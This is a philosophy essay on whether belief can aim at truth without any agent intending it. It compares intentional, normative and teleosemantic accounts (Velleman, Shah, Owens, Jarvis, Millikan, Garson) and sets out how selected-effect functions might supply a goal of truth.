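# Truth as the Function of Belief: How a System Can Have Truth as Its Goal Without Anyone Intending It

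## The question and what must be settled to answer it

Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "belief aims at truth" in 1973, and it is now common in the philosophy of mind and the theory of knowledge. Most philosophers who use it now mean that a false belief is a failure of some sort, which sets beliefs apart from other states of mind. For example, something is wrong with a belief that snow is black, but nothing is wrong with merely imagining it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, which gives this example, also lists what philosophers hope to explain with the phrase, including why it is difficult to believe something at will, say for a reward, and why it is odd to assert "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining", even though the sentence does not contradict itself and may be true.

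The word "aims" is a problem because aims usually belong to agents who have something in mind, and most believers never set out to believe truly. A baby who looks for a toy behind a cushion seems to believe that the toy is there. To have true belief as her purpose, she would need some idea of what a belief is and of how a true one differs from a false one, and it seems unlikely that a baby has either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* similarly reports that many philosophers think children and lower animals know things by perception and memory, yet lack the concepts to think about what gives them that knowledge. Adults usually form beliefs without this purpose too. Someone who glances out of the window and sees rain comes to believe that it is raining without first deciding to get the matter right.

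(One could escape part of the puzzle by denying that babies and animals have beliefs at all. Donald Davidson thought that belief requires language. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, mention his view but point out that most current accounts of belief leave room for believers without language. And Davidson's view does nothing about the adult at the window.)

So either the saying is a metaphor, or a belief can have truth as its goal without the believer having that goal in mind. We need several distinctions that everyday talk blurs to settle whether the second is possible and how anyone could tell that a particular animal or machine has such beliefs.

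### Representation and belief

A representation is a state or object that portrays the world as being a certain way. Beliefs, perceptions, maps, diagrams and sentences are all representations. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), they all have truth conditions. A truth condition is the way the world must be for the representation to be true. The belief that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false if he did not. A belief's truth condition divides all the ways things might have gone into those that fit the belief and those that do not. The believer need not be able to describe this division in words. Papineau allows that the truth conditions of a perception or a picture may be too dense and complex to put into words (people tend to call a perception "accurate" where they would call a belief "true").

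A belief needs more than a truth condition. A conjecture, hope or daydream that Elvis is in Paris has the same truth condition as the belief, and it too can match the facts. But the believer takes this to be how things are, and this difference affects what the state does. On the usual account, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini set out, a belief typically arises from evidence. The believer then acts in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true, and she treats its content as settled when she reasons about other things. In their example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. If she had only supposed, for the sake of argument, that there was one, she would have had no reason to get up.

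Belief also differs from knowledge, because someone can believe that it is raining in Paris when it isn't, but can't know it. Belief is therefore less closely tied to truth than knowledge is, and more closely tied than imagination is. This is a large part of why people are tempted to say that belief aims at truth. Someone can aim at a thing and miss it, and a false belief misses the truth but is still a belief.

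### Intended aims, functions and norms

"Aim" covers at least three notions in this debate, and they come apart as soon as one asks what a failure would consist in.

An intended aim is a result that an agent represents and tries to bring about. A detective who wants to find out who took the money has the truth as an intended aim. If she accuses the wrong man, she has failed at something she was trying to do.

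A thing's function is what it is for, so a thing that doesn't perform its function has failed, whether or not anyone has the result in mind. The heart, for example, is for pumping blood, so a heart that doesn't pump has failed. It also makes a thumping noise that is useful to doctors, but thumping isn't its function, because a heart that pumped silently would have nothing wrong with it. If evolution produced the heart, nobody intended it to pump. People also had working hearts long before anyone worked out that the heart is a pump.

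The possibility of malfunction shows that a function is more than a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the case of a pineal gland so damaged that it cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, which is why the gland counts as damaged. The same entry contrasts the heart with a computer's trackpad. When we say that the trackpad is for moving the cursor, we may mean only that its designer or user intended it for that. The heart has no designer, and philosophers disagree about what makes pumping, rather than thumping, its function. The most popular answer is past natural selection.

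A norm is a standard by which things count as correct or incorrect. The rules of chess are norms. Moving a bishop straight up the board is illegal, whatever the player wants and whether or not she knows the rules. Many philosophers think the saying that belief aims at truth also states a norm. They take "aims" as a metaphor for the claim that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. This norm can hold even if many beliefs violate it, just as the rules of chess still apply when a player cheats.

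Functions bring modest norms with them, since they set a standard for working properly. But philosophers who base theories of representation on functions generally take these norms to be descriptive. "This gland should be secreting melatonin" describes the gland and implies nothing about what anybody ought to do. An account of belief in terms of functions might show that a false belief is a failure in the way that a feeble heartbeat is. Showing that we owe it to ourselves or to others to believe the truth would take a further argument.

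### Whose intention is missing?

"Without an agent's intention" can mean two things. On the weak reading, the system itself does not intend to get things right, but someone else may have intended it to. On the strong reading, nobody intends this, neither the system nor its designers, trainers or users.

A heart meets both readings, but a thermostat meets only the weak one. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip made of two metals, which bends as the temperature changes. Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tried to explain representation in terms of functions, counted the strip as a representation of the temperature because its function is to indicate the temperature. The strip has no intentions, so the thermostat meets the weak reading. It fails the strong one because, as Stich (1990) explains in setting out Dretske's view in *Building Belief*, the thermostat's designer determines the strip's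 function.

The strong reading matters for a reason beyond tidiness, which Papineau introduces through language. The English sentence about Elvis means what it does because English speakers connect it with a certain thought. If that thought gets its truth condition from a further thought that interprets it, the further thought needs interpreting too, and so on without end. So some states must represent the world without getting their meaning from someone else's mind. Philosophers call this original intentionality ("intentionality" is their word for being about something, and has no special link with intending). A thermostat cannot stop the regress if its strip represents the temperature only because a designer had thoughts about temperature. Any theory that uses functions to explain original intentionality must therefore find functions that do not depend on anybody's thoughts.

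The strong reading is harder to apply to cases of training than to the thermostat or the heart. Dretske's central cases of belief come from conditioning. A psychologist puts a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food, but only while a light is on. The rat already has some internal state that occurs when the light is on. Training causes this state, which had no connection to bar pressing before, to make the rat press the bar. On Dretske's account, the state causes the pressing because it indicates the light. It thereby acquires the function of indicating the light and becomes a belief or, in Stich's phrase, "at least a proto-belief".

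The experimenter wants the rat to press the bar when the light comes on, but she need never have thought about the state in the rat's head, let alone wanted it to be accurate. It would be odd to say that the rat fails the strong reading merely because somebody arranged its training. A better, narrower test is whether anyone intended these particular states to be true or accurate, and whether they have their function only because of that intention. The thermostat meets both conditions. If Dretske is right about conditioning, the rat does not meet the second, even if the experimenter has a theory about rat brains.

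### What to ask of any system

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a state represents by the functions of the state, or of the systems that produce and use it. In *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) traces it to work by Ruth Millikan (1984) and Papineau (1984 and 1987) in the mid-1980s. Dretske's contributions followed in 1986 and 1988. If a theory of this kind is right, a creature that nobody designed and that has never had a thought about truth can have states that represent the world and can misrepresent it.

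That is not enough to show that truth is the goal of the creature or of anything inside it. To decide whether a given system has truth as its goal, one has to answer the following questions.

1. Is truth an intended aim? Sometimes it plainly is, as with the detective. Some philosophers go much further and build the intention into belief itself. According to many theorists, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* reports, part of what it is to believe something is to intend to form true beliefs. A reader who accepts that must either find such an intention in the baby or take her beliefs away.

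2. If truth is not an intended aim, does the system have functions at all, and from what source? Natural selection, learning and the purposes of designers or users are all candidates, and the source decides whether the system could meet the strong reading or only the weak one.

3. What do its states represent? Nobody can say whether a state is true without knowing its truth condition, and a function may not pin that down. Stich presses the point against Dretske with the rat. Its internal state indicates that the light is on, but also that a certain switch is closed, and that pressing the bar will now bring food. In the experiment these go together. If the food dispenser jams while the light is on, "the light is on" is true and "pressing will bring food" is false, so whether the rat is mistaken depends on which of them its state represents. Stich confesses that he has no idea how to choose.

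4. Is truth the function, or only usefulness? Natural selection favours traits that help animals to survive and reproduce, and a false belief can do that too. An inflated opinion of one's own standing might make one more enterprising. Papineau thinks that, for representations, being true and fulfilling a biological function coincide once one has identified the right function. His critics think that biology supplies only practical success, and that truth has to come from somewhere else.

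5. Does the concept of belief settle the matter by itself? If it does, then anything with beliefs has truth as a goal in whatever sense the concept supplies, and no one needs to study its evolution or training to establish that much.

The last of these needs two technical terms, which people often conflate. A feature is constitutive of a thing if it belongs to what the thing is, so that nothing could be that thing without it. A claim is a priori if one can know it just by understanding the concepts involved, without observation or experiment. Being unmarried is constitutive of being a bachelor, and anyone who understands the word can work this out. Being H2O is constitutive of being water, but this is not a priori, because people understood the word "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry.

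The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the aim of belief describes both views of belief's truth-goal. Some philosophers hold that anyone who grasps the concept of belief must think of beliefs as directed at truth, just as anyone who grasps the concept of a bachelor must think of bachelors as unmarried. Others hold that being directed at truth belongs to the nature of belief, as being H2O belongs to the nature of water, so someone could grasp the concept without seeing this. Teleosemantics fits the second view better. Its defenders usually offer it as an account of what representations really are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on such a view our everyday skill at recognising thoughts makes us no more expert on their nature than our skill at recognising water makes us expert on the nature of water. A third group denies that belief has any such constitutive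 goal and holds that its causal role in reasoning and action is enough to distinguish it from imagining.

Tyler Burge, an opponent of teleosemantics, argues from what belief is to the conclusion that every belief has the function of being true, which he takes to be neither a biological nor a practical function. He says something similar about perception in an interview, Burge and Muñoz-Suárez's *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), where the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". If an argument of this kind works, it removes much of the need to investigate evolutionary history, but one still has to find out whether the system in question has beliefs. Few people worry about this for thermostats, but it is disputed for large language models. Mandelbaum and Ballarini remark that the older literature mostly allowed artificial systems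 beliefs only on undemanding theories of belief, or in a borrowed sense, and that these models have called that assumption into question.

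## Checking whether truth is something the believer intends

A woman reaches a station late at night and wonders whether the last train has gone. The departure board is blank and the platform is empty, so she concludes that it has. At home, her dog hears a car slow down outside and runs to the door, expecting her. Both are mistaken, because the train is late and the car belongs to a neighbour.

We naturally say that the woman was trying to get something right and failed, but we say this much less naturally of the dog. If the aim of belief is always an aim of the believer, though, then either the dog was also trying to get something right or it had no belief that could be mistaken.

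### What Williams's slogan claims

Williams meant something fairly modest by "belief aims at truth". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used the phrase to sum up three points: we assess beliefs as true or false; to believe something is to believe that it is true; and anyone who says "I believe that the train has gone" is, in a qualified way, claiming that it has. None of these points is about intention. The second also does not distinguish belief from other states, since to hope that the train is late is to hope that it is true that the train is late.

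The idea of an intention has more to do with what Williams wrote about the will. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, quotes his remark that if he could acquire a belief at will, whatever the truth of the matter, it is unclear that "I could seriously think of it as a belief". Suppose someone offers the woman a large sum to believe that she is seven feet tall. She can say it or imagine it, but she can't come to believe it just by deciding to. An aim would explain why. Owens compares shooting at a goal. Nobody can do that by deliberately throwing the ball into the stands, however much money is on offer, because part of shooting at a goal is trying to hit it. (There are rival explanations. *No Epistemic Norm or Aim Needed* (2020) traces our inability to believe whatever we want to the way conscious reasoning works, together with an ordinary account of the concept of belief.)

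In Owens's formulation of the proposal, an attitude to a proposition aims at truth if and only if anyone who takes that attitude does so with the purpose of taking it only if the proposition is true. This aim requires believers to avoid error but not to collect truths. It applies to each belief separately, so someone who adopts a falsehood because it will lead her to many truths is not aiming at truth in that belief. A careless believer pursues the aim badly but still has it, just as a very poor shot is still aiming at the target.

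### Steglich-Petersen and the believer's own aim

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen takes the proposal literally in *No Norm Needed* (2006), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He compares believing with concealing. To conceal a letter is to put it somewhere with the goal that nobody will find it. If I accidentally drop it behind a cupboard, I have lost it but haven't concealed it. Similarly, to believe a proposition is to accept it with the purpose of getting its truth or falsity right. "Accept" here covers every way of regarding something as true, including assuming it for the sake of argument.

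The woman's conclusion about the train fits this well, but her belief that the board is blank does not, because she had it as soon as she looked up. Steglich-Petersen grants that processes below the level of intention regulate many of our beliefs. He says that these states can still count as beliefs if they are "conducive to the hypothetical aim of someone intending to form a belief" in the full sense. The dog's expectation might also qualify, since a state that usually arises when the owner comes home would be of some use to anyone who wanted to know whether she was back.

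But a hypothetical aim may be one that nobody has. A log lying across a stream would be useful to someone who wanted to cross, but if nobody does, the log fails at nothing when it rots. If the dog's expectation has only this sort of connection with truth, we can measure it against a goal, but the goal doesn't belong to the dog or to anything in it. Steglich-Petersen has also put his view in a way that concedes more. In *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again* (2017), he describes the earlier paper as arguing that mechanisms below the level of intention can also realise the aim, provided they share certain features with intentions. David Velleman had already proposed something close to this.

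### Velleman's second way of having the aim

A seminar handout, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), sets out the position of Velleman's essay "On the Aim of Belief" (2000) step by step. Velleman begins with acceptance, which he defines as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires and wishes if the accepted proposition were true. Both belief and make-believe dispose people to act in this way. For example, a child who imagines that she is an elephant beside a pail of water moves her "trunk" towards the chair that stands for the pail. So the influence on action cannot be what makes a state a belief. Velleman thinks a state is a belief because the believer accepts the proposition with the aim of accepting it only if it is true.

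Velleman allows two ways of having this aim. In the first, the person intends to accept the proposition only if it is true, and her intention controls whether she accepts it. In the second, a cognitive system inside her controls whether she accepts it, and natural selection, education or both have designed that system to make her accept only truths. He needs the second way because we form the vast majority of our beliefs automatically, without setting out to find the truth. On this account, the woman's verdict on the train may involve the first way, her belief about the board involves the second, and the dog has only the second.

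This accommodates the dog, but only by dropping the requirement of an intention. A system designed to produce a result has a function, even if nothing in the system has that result in mind. So Velleman's theory explains a small class of beliefs by intention and the rest by function. It also faces any problems that functional accounts face. For example, the handout describes a world that came into existence fifteen years ago, with inhabitants who seem to have beliefs even though nothing designed their minds. A defender of Velleman might have to deny that they believe anything.

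Even the first way has problems. In one counterexample, which the handout credits to Rosen, a history teacher tells pupils to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. A pupil who obeys intends to imagine only what is true, but that does not make her believe what she imagines. Perhaps she is only forming mental pictures and not accepting anything in Velleman's sense. If that reply fails, intending to get things right is not enough to turn an acceptance into a belief.

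Velleman later withdrew the claim that belief has a literal aim. Shah and Velleman (2005) explain in *Doxastic Deliberation* that perception produces many beliefs without the subject having any goal or intention, so a theory that required a literal aim would rule out most beliefs. They still hold that something must regulate belief for truth, and that any mechanism that tracks the truth will do. But they deny that the standard of correctness follows from this regulation, because how a state ought to turn out need not depend on what controls it. For example, if some mechanism reliably brings a dog to the door at six o'clock, it doesn't follow that the dog is in error when it stays in its basket.

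### Asking whether to believe

*How Truth Governs Belief* (Shah, 2003) starts from the observation that when someone asks whether to believe something, she must immediately recognise that only the answer to whether it is true will settle the question. Philosophers call this transparency, because one looks straight through the first question to the second. If a stranger tells a woman that the last train left ten minutes ago, "Should I believe him?" immediately becomes "Has it left?" Supposing and imagining do not work like this. For example, whether to imagine a train pulling in depends on what she wants from the daydream.

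Shah thinks transparency is a problem for the view that truth is a goal people bring to their deliberation. If truth were such a goal, the woman would have to take a further step between finding out that the train had left and settling whether to believe it. She would reason: the train has left, it is good to believe the truth about trains, so I should believe that it has left. Nobody reasons like that, and she doesn't seem to need the middle premise.

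A defender of the aim could reply that it is built into belief, so the woman has it from the start and needs no extra premise. Shah and Velleman answer with a dilemma. Wishful thinking sometimes influences belief, so the tendency to respond to evidence must be weak enough to allow other influences. But when someone deliberates about what to believe, only the truth counts, so the tendency must also be strong enough to exclude those influences, and no single strength can do both. They conclude that the concept of belief contains a standard, that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and that this standard binds people when they use the concept. The woman's longing for a train may affect what she thinks she hears down the line, but once she asks herself what to believe, she can't offer the longing as a reason.

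In *Aims and Exclusivity*, Sullivan-Bissett stresses that the claim about deliberation is descriptive. It concerns what can move people when they deliberate and does not imply that evidence alone produces beliefs. Not everyone agrees that a theory of belief has to explain what the claim describes. In *Transparency belongs to action, not to belief*, Viedge treats it as a feature of deliberating, which is something people do.

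The dog never asks whether to believe that its owner is outside, so we can't learn from transparency what goes on in the dog. Shah and Velleman say that many beliefs form without the subject using the concept of belief, and that the norm of truth need not control how those beliefs form. Their theory implies that if we call the dog's state a belief, we apply the standard of truth to it. This leaves open whether anything about the dog makes that standard the right one.

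### Believers without the concept, and a regress

Like the baby looking for her toy, the dog seems to have no concept of truth. This is an objection to the intentional view, but as it stands it is a little too quick, because the aim can be stated without the word "true", as the aim to accept that she is here only if she is here. A creature could have that purpose without any general notion of truth, but it would need some way of representing its own accepting, since the purpose is about that accepting.

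A dog has purposes, such as reaching its owner, and it may run to the window to look for her. Finding her would satisfy that purpose, and a mistaken expectation matters only because it sends the dog to the wrong place. To show that the dog also intends its expectation to be right, we would need evidence that it distinguishes how things are from how it takes them to be. Without such evidence, someone who holds that every belief involves this intention must either deny that the dog believes anything or, like Steglich-Petersen and Velleman, count some states as beliefs on a different basis.

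The theory also leads to a regress, for adults as much as for dogs. Suppose the woman forms her belief about the train with the purpose of believing it only if it is so. She must choose some means to pursue that purpose deliberately, and here her means is the evidence of the blank board. She can choose it only if she already believes that a blank board indicates that no more trains are coming. But according to the theory, she must have formed that belief with the same purpose and by some means, which required an earlier belief about means, and so on, so she could never have formed a first belief.

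Owens raises a version of this problem but says his opponents need not solve it. They want to explain why evidence bears on what a person should believe, he says, and they can do that without explaining how she came to regard something as evidence. That seems fair for the rationality of belief, but it is less help to anyone who says that every belief comes about through the believer's pursuit of truth. Such a theorist can stop the regress with beliefs that are innate or that perception supplies unsought, but the believer did not pursue those. The theorist can also say that we sometimes carry out an intention without any belief about how to do it, as when we bend a finger, and that accepting what we see may be like that. But then the woman's eyes and brain explain why she accepts one thing and not another, and her intention no longer helps to explain it.

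So the regress leaves the woman's deliberate verdict alone. What it rules out is that beliefs are like this all the way down.

### Guessing, and whether truth can be weighed

Owens also objects to the deliberate cases. He grants that some mental acts, such as guessing, aim at truth. A false guess has failed as a guess, and someone who isn't trying to be right isn't guessing. He then asks whether believing works the same way.

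In Owens's example, a quiz master offers a contestant $1 million for saying correctly whether the earth's population is greater than 7 billion. She has no idea, but she wins nothing if she stays silent, so she ought to guess. She ought to guess even if she has to get within ten million of the right number, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning would be worth $1,000 on average. If clues were going to arrive one by one, it might be sensible to wait for a few. How much evidence a guess needs thus depends on what else the guesser wants, because we normally weigh our aims against each other.

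The same contestant would be unreasonable to *believe* that the population is over 7 billion. One possible explanation is that she cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about avoiding false guesses. Owens objects that she would then have to prefer avoiding one mistake about demography to an even chance of a million dollars, which he says no sane person does. Another possible explanation is that only intellectual goals, such as avoiding error and having views on many subjects, count when we form beliefs. Owens doubts that we can separate these goals from practical ones, because which subjects are worth having views on depends on what matters to us.

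We also have more control over guessing than over believing. The contestant can tell herself that time is short, and guess. The woman at the station can tell herself that it is cold and she has thought about trains for long enough, which may get her to stop checking or ring for a taxi, but it won't get her to believe that the train has gone. Owens concludes that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and that calling it an aim explains nothing further.

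Steglich-Petersen replies that the weighing Owens looks for happens when we decide whether to pursue a question, not when we answer it. Steglich-Petersen describes a teacher who could find out which of her pupils broke a window but would then have to scold the culprit. She weighs learning the truth against the unpleasantness of scolding and may decide not to pursue the question. If she does pursue it, her dislike of scolding plays no part in how she answers it. Other aims can work like this. Suppose I have resolved to go to a restaurant if and only if it got good reviews. While I am carrying out that resolution, only the reviews matter, but I can still abandon it because I am tired.

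Ema Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof made two objections to this. First, the aim Owens discusses is to believe something *only if* it is true, and the teacher can satisfy that by believing nothing, so she has nothing to weigh. Second, Owens was talking about deciding what to believe about a question, which is different from deciding whether to take it up. Steglich-Petersen answers the first objection by saying that he means the aim of believing something *if and only if* it is true, which people have about particular questions, never about all questions at once. He adds that even an "only if" aim can compete with others. Someone who aims to attend staff meetings only if there will be cake may have to weigh this against staying on good terms with the head of department. He agrees with the second objection that the two decisions are different, but thinks that one aim links them. The teacher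 adopts the aim when she decides to take up the question, and it then limits what can count when she decides what to believe. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof, in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims*, maintain that Owens's challenge still stands.

The restaurant case seems to show that Owens's inference is too quick. An aim can dominate one stage of deliberation and still be a real aim, because the agent weighed it, or could have weighed it, at another stage. But this answers Owens only for questions that people choose to pursue. Suppose the teacher has decided that she would rather not know, and then sees the ball leave a pupil's hand. She will still believe that he broke the window. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general objection of this kind from Kelly (2003), that we form beliefs as soon as the evidence is in front of us, even on matters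 that don't interest us and on some where we would prefer to have no belief.

### Standards that nobody follows

The teacher's unwanted belief can still be false, and so can the dog's, so perhaps a standard can apply to a state even if nobody is trying to meet it. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny this for any norm that is supposed to belong to the content of a mental state. In "Against Content Normativity" (2009), they assume that such a norm would have to guide the thinker. Jarvis explains in *Norms of Intentionality* why this leads to a regress. To follow a norm intentionally, a thinker must already have states with content. If those states have content only because of norms, she must have followed some norms earlier, and so on.

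Glüer and Wikforss have also argued that the truth norm cannot guide anyone in forming beliefs. Suppose the woman should believe that the train has gone only if it has. To apply this norm, she first has to settle whether the train has gone. By then she already has a belief about it, so it is too late for the norm to guide her.

Jarvis accepts that norms of content cannot guide in this way and concludes that they don't have to. In his main example, Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing the city. By chance, the two drawings are identical. Joe's map is wrong wherever it departs from the actual streets, but José's plan isn't, because those are the streets he proposes to change. The difference must therefore lie in what each drawing is for. Joe's map can be wrong even though neither drawing follows a rule.

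A thing can also fail to meet a standard that does not apply to it. A plastic spoon and a broken mousetrap both fail to catch mice, but only the mousetrap is defective for that reason. Jarvis suggests that beliefs are like the mousetrap. A state is the belief that the owner is outside partly because it is correct if and only if she is outside. The "ought" here applies to the state and gives the believer no instructions. So it is no objection that the dog cannot understand it, or that the woman cannot consult it before she makes up her mind.

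Jarvis seems right that a standard can apply without anyone following it. Whether this "ought" is normative in some deeper sense matters less here, because a functional standard is enough for something to count as failing. The weak point is where the standard comes from. A mousetrap is for catching mice because people make and use it for that, and Joe's map is a map because Joe meant it as one. If standards always came from somebody's intentions, the regress would return, with the designer's thoughts in place of the thinker's. Jarvis sees this and gives the heart as an example of something that has a function but no designer. His reply to Glüer and Wikforss therefore depends on some things having purposes that no agent gave them.

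### How to recognise an intended aim

If an agent intends its beliefs to be true, this should show in how it handles a question. A belief that changes when the facts change isn't evidence of this intention, because perception alone may cause the change. The dog, for example, stops expecting its owner when the car drives on. Resistance to bribes isn't evidence either, because a belief can resist them without anybody having formed it on purpose. No reward would make the woman believe that the board was full of trains while she was looking at it, yet she never set out to have a view about the board.

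Weighing how much the answer matters is better evidence that a believer intends truth. If missing the train means a night on a bench, the woman will check the timetable and look for a member of staff. If a friend offers her a lift, she may stop caring whether the train has gone. An agent that takes more trouble when a mistake would be worse, and drops the question when the answer no longer matters, is treating the answer as something to pursue. This evidence is still not decisive, because a dog might search longer for its owner when it is hungry, and it is pursuing its owner rather than the truth about where its owner is.

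It helps to look at how the agent chooses its evidence. Suppose a passer-by mentions that the board is broken. The woman stops relying on it at once, even though it has never misled her, because she understands that a broken board is no guide to the trains. The dog may learn to ignore the neighbour's car, but it could learn this through repeated disappointment, without thinking about what makes an expectation right.

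The clearest sign of whether an agent intends to believe the truth is what the agent would count as success. The woman might be offered a pill that would make her certain that a train is coming. She might take it if she only wanted to feel better. If she wanted to know whether the train had gone, she could see before taking the pill that it would be useless to her. To see this, she has to compare the belief she would have with the way things are, and care about the difference. Someone who claims that an animal intends its beliefs to be true needs to find behaviour that calls for the same explanation.

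## Finding a function in a system's history or design

The dog at the door shows no sign of comparing its expectations with the facts. If its expectation still fails at something when the car turns out to be the neighbour's, then the expectation, or whatever in the dog produced it, must have a function. Velleman and Jarvis both came to rely on functions that no agent gave. To apply that idea to a particular system, we need a way to find out what something is for without appealing to anyone's intentions.

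### A procedure, tried out on the heart

Most defenders of teleosemantics mean by "function" a selected-effect function, which is the past effect of a trait that explains, through selection or some similar process, why the trait is there now. (Millikan's term is "proper function".) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an influential version by Karen Neander. On her definition, an organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did to help the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, provided that this is what caused selection to favour the genes behind the organ. As a procedure, it comes to this:

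1. Name the trait and the lineage it belongs to. Here the trait is somebody's heart, and the lineage runs back through the hearts of that person's ancestors.
2. List what the members of the lineage did. They pumped blood, thumped, added to the body's weight and took up room in the chest.
3. Find the effect that explains why the trait persisted. Ancestors whose hearts pumped badly tended to die young and leave few offspring, while those with unusually quiet hearts did no worse than anyone else.
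4. State the conditions under which the trait had that effect. Ancestral hearts pumped when they had blood, intact vessels and a supply of oxygen.

The third step distinguishes pumping from making a noise. Every ancestor's heart did both, so we can't tell which is the function just from what hearts did. But pumping kept people alive, while the noise was a by-product, and doctors began using it much too late for that to explain why people have hearts.

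The fourth step, picking out the circumstances, is easy to skip because people usually just say that a thing does its job "under normal conditions". Using mice as an example, Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, concludes that we have to look at something like the conditions mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them survive. Defining normal conditions as those in which the thing works properly would be circular, since working properly is what we are trying to define. Average conditions fail too. If somebody threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and the main thing the remaining mouse would be disposed to do in those conditions is explode. The conditions that suit a mouse best also fail, because they include a world without cats. So we need history both to pick out the effect and to pick out the circumstances.

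The third step sometimes turns up a chain of effects. In one of Neander's examples, selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin in some antelopes. It takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes live on higher ground, where richer summer pasture makes them healthier. All of these effects help to explain why the trait spread, so they all seem to belong to its function. This is not a problem for haemoglobin, but it matters a good deal for representational states, because which effect is chosen as the function may affect what a state represents.

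One also has to decide how far back in a trait's history to look. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors because they were good for flying, but flying is not the function of a penguin's flippers. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore hold that a trait's function depends on recent selection. Such selection can preserve a trait without changing it, by removing harmful mutations. One proposal is that a trait keeps its function even when there are no such mutations for a while, as long as it remains useful.

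We can discover what a heart is for without tracing its evolutionary history. William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Some critics conclude that "function" cannot have anything to do with selection. Millikan replies that she is saying what functions turn out to be, not what people mean by the word. Intricate, useful structure is an excellent sign of a function but not what makes it a function, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign that a substance is acidic but not what makes it acidic.

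### Role, propensity and design

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. This kind of function, a role function, needs no history, but it depends on which capacity one wants to explain. The heart's role function is pumping if one wants to explain the body's capacity to feed its tissues, but it may well be thumping if one wants to explain a clinic's capacity to diagnose patients. Clouds have role functions too, since they make the rain that keeps the soil moist. Millikan agrees that clouds function as rain producers but says they have no purpose, and indeed nothing has gone wrong with a cloud that drifts away without raining.

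Role functions cannot account for the most important kind of malfunction. On Cummins's account, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a heart too diseased to pump no longer has the function of pumping. Some of his supporters accept this and say that biology can manage without the concept of malfunction. Others say that a part malfunctions when it does something statistically unusual for parts of its type. Millikan makes the good point against the second group that a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, even though attracting one is its function.

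Propensity theories define a trait's function by the effects it tends to have, and officially they require no history. In the version John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter published in 1987, a trait's function is roughly the effect by which it tends to help its bearer survive in its natural habitat. A helpful mutation therefore has a function from the start, whereas on the selected-effect theory its first occurrence has none. Malfunction is harder to explain, since a heart that cannot pump has no tendency to help its bearer. The theorist has to say that hearts in general have the tendency and that the one that cannot pump is still a heart. Nanay (2014) points out in *Teleosemantics without Etiology* that this requires an independent account of what makes something a heart. The theory also needs an account of which habitat is the natural one, and it is hard to see how to give either account without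 mentioning ancestors.

A thing has a design function because people made it, deployed it or use it for some purpose. Design functions easily allow for malfunction, since a can opener so badly made that it never opens a can is still a can opener. They also require a history, though often a short one, because somebody must have made the thing or put it to use. But a design function may, like the thermostat's, meet only the weak reading of "without an agent's intention". Millikan thinks that design functions are ultimately indirect selected-effect functions, because intentions themselves have functions. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, also wants a single analysis of evolved functions and those that come from human intentions, and tries to get it by adding a clause about contributions to goals.

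The selected-effect notion of function is therefore the most useful for explaining how a system can have truth as its goal without anyone intending it, because it allows for malfunction and does not depend on anybody's purposes. Its drawback is that it makes functions depend on the past.

### Selection without evolution

A dog's ears have a long evolutionary history, but the dog learned within its own lifetime to expect one particular woman to get out of the car. If evolution were the only thing that could confer functions directly, we would need a further explanation of how most animal beliefs get theirs.

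For Dretske, learning could provide the history, as with the rat in the box. He continued to hold that a state's content can explain behaviour only if the state has such a history of learning.

Learning by trial and error looks rather like natural selection. When a pigeon is put in a box where pecking a button produces food, it at first scratches the floor, pecks at various things and occasionally hits the button. Over time, it pecks the button more often and scratches less. In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury (2008) compares this process with a general definition of selection by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, which requires repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, where the interaction affects what gets copied. The pigeon's learning seems to meet this definition if each peck counts as a kind of descendant of earlier pecks.

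*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) drops the requirement that a trait be copied to have a function. On this theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its being reproduced, or simply retained, more than others in a population. Connections between brain cells can therefore have functions, because some connections last while others disappear, even though none of them reproduces.

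An obvious worry is that this lets in too much. Waves grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so a beach retains its hard rocks, yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting waves. Kingsbury uses this example to show that selection needs copying. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks that wear away independently are not a population in this sense, while competing connections in a brain may be. (What if the rocks sometimes shelter one another, though? The definition seems to need some account of how strong the effects have to be.)

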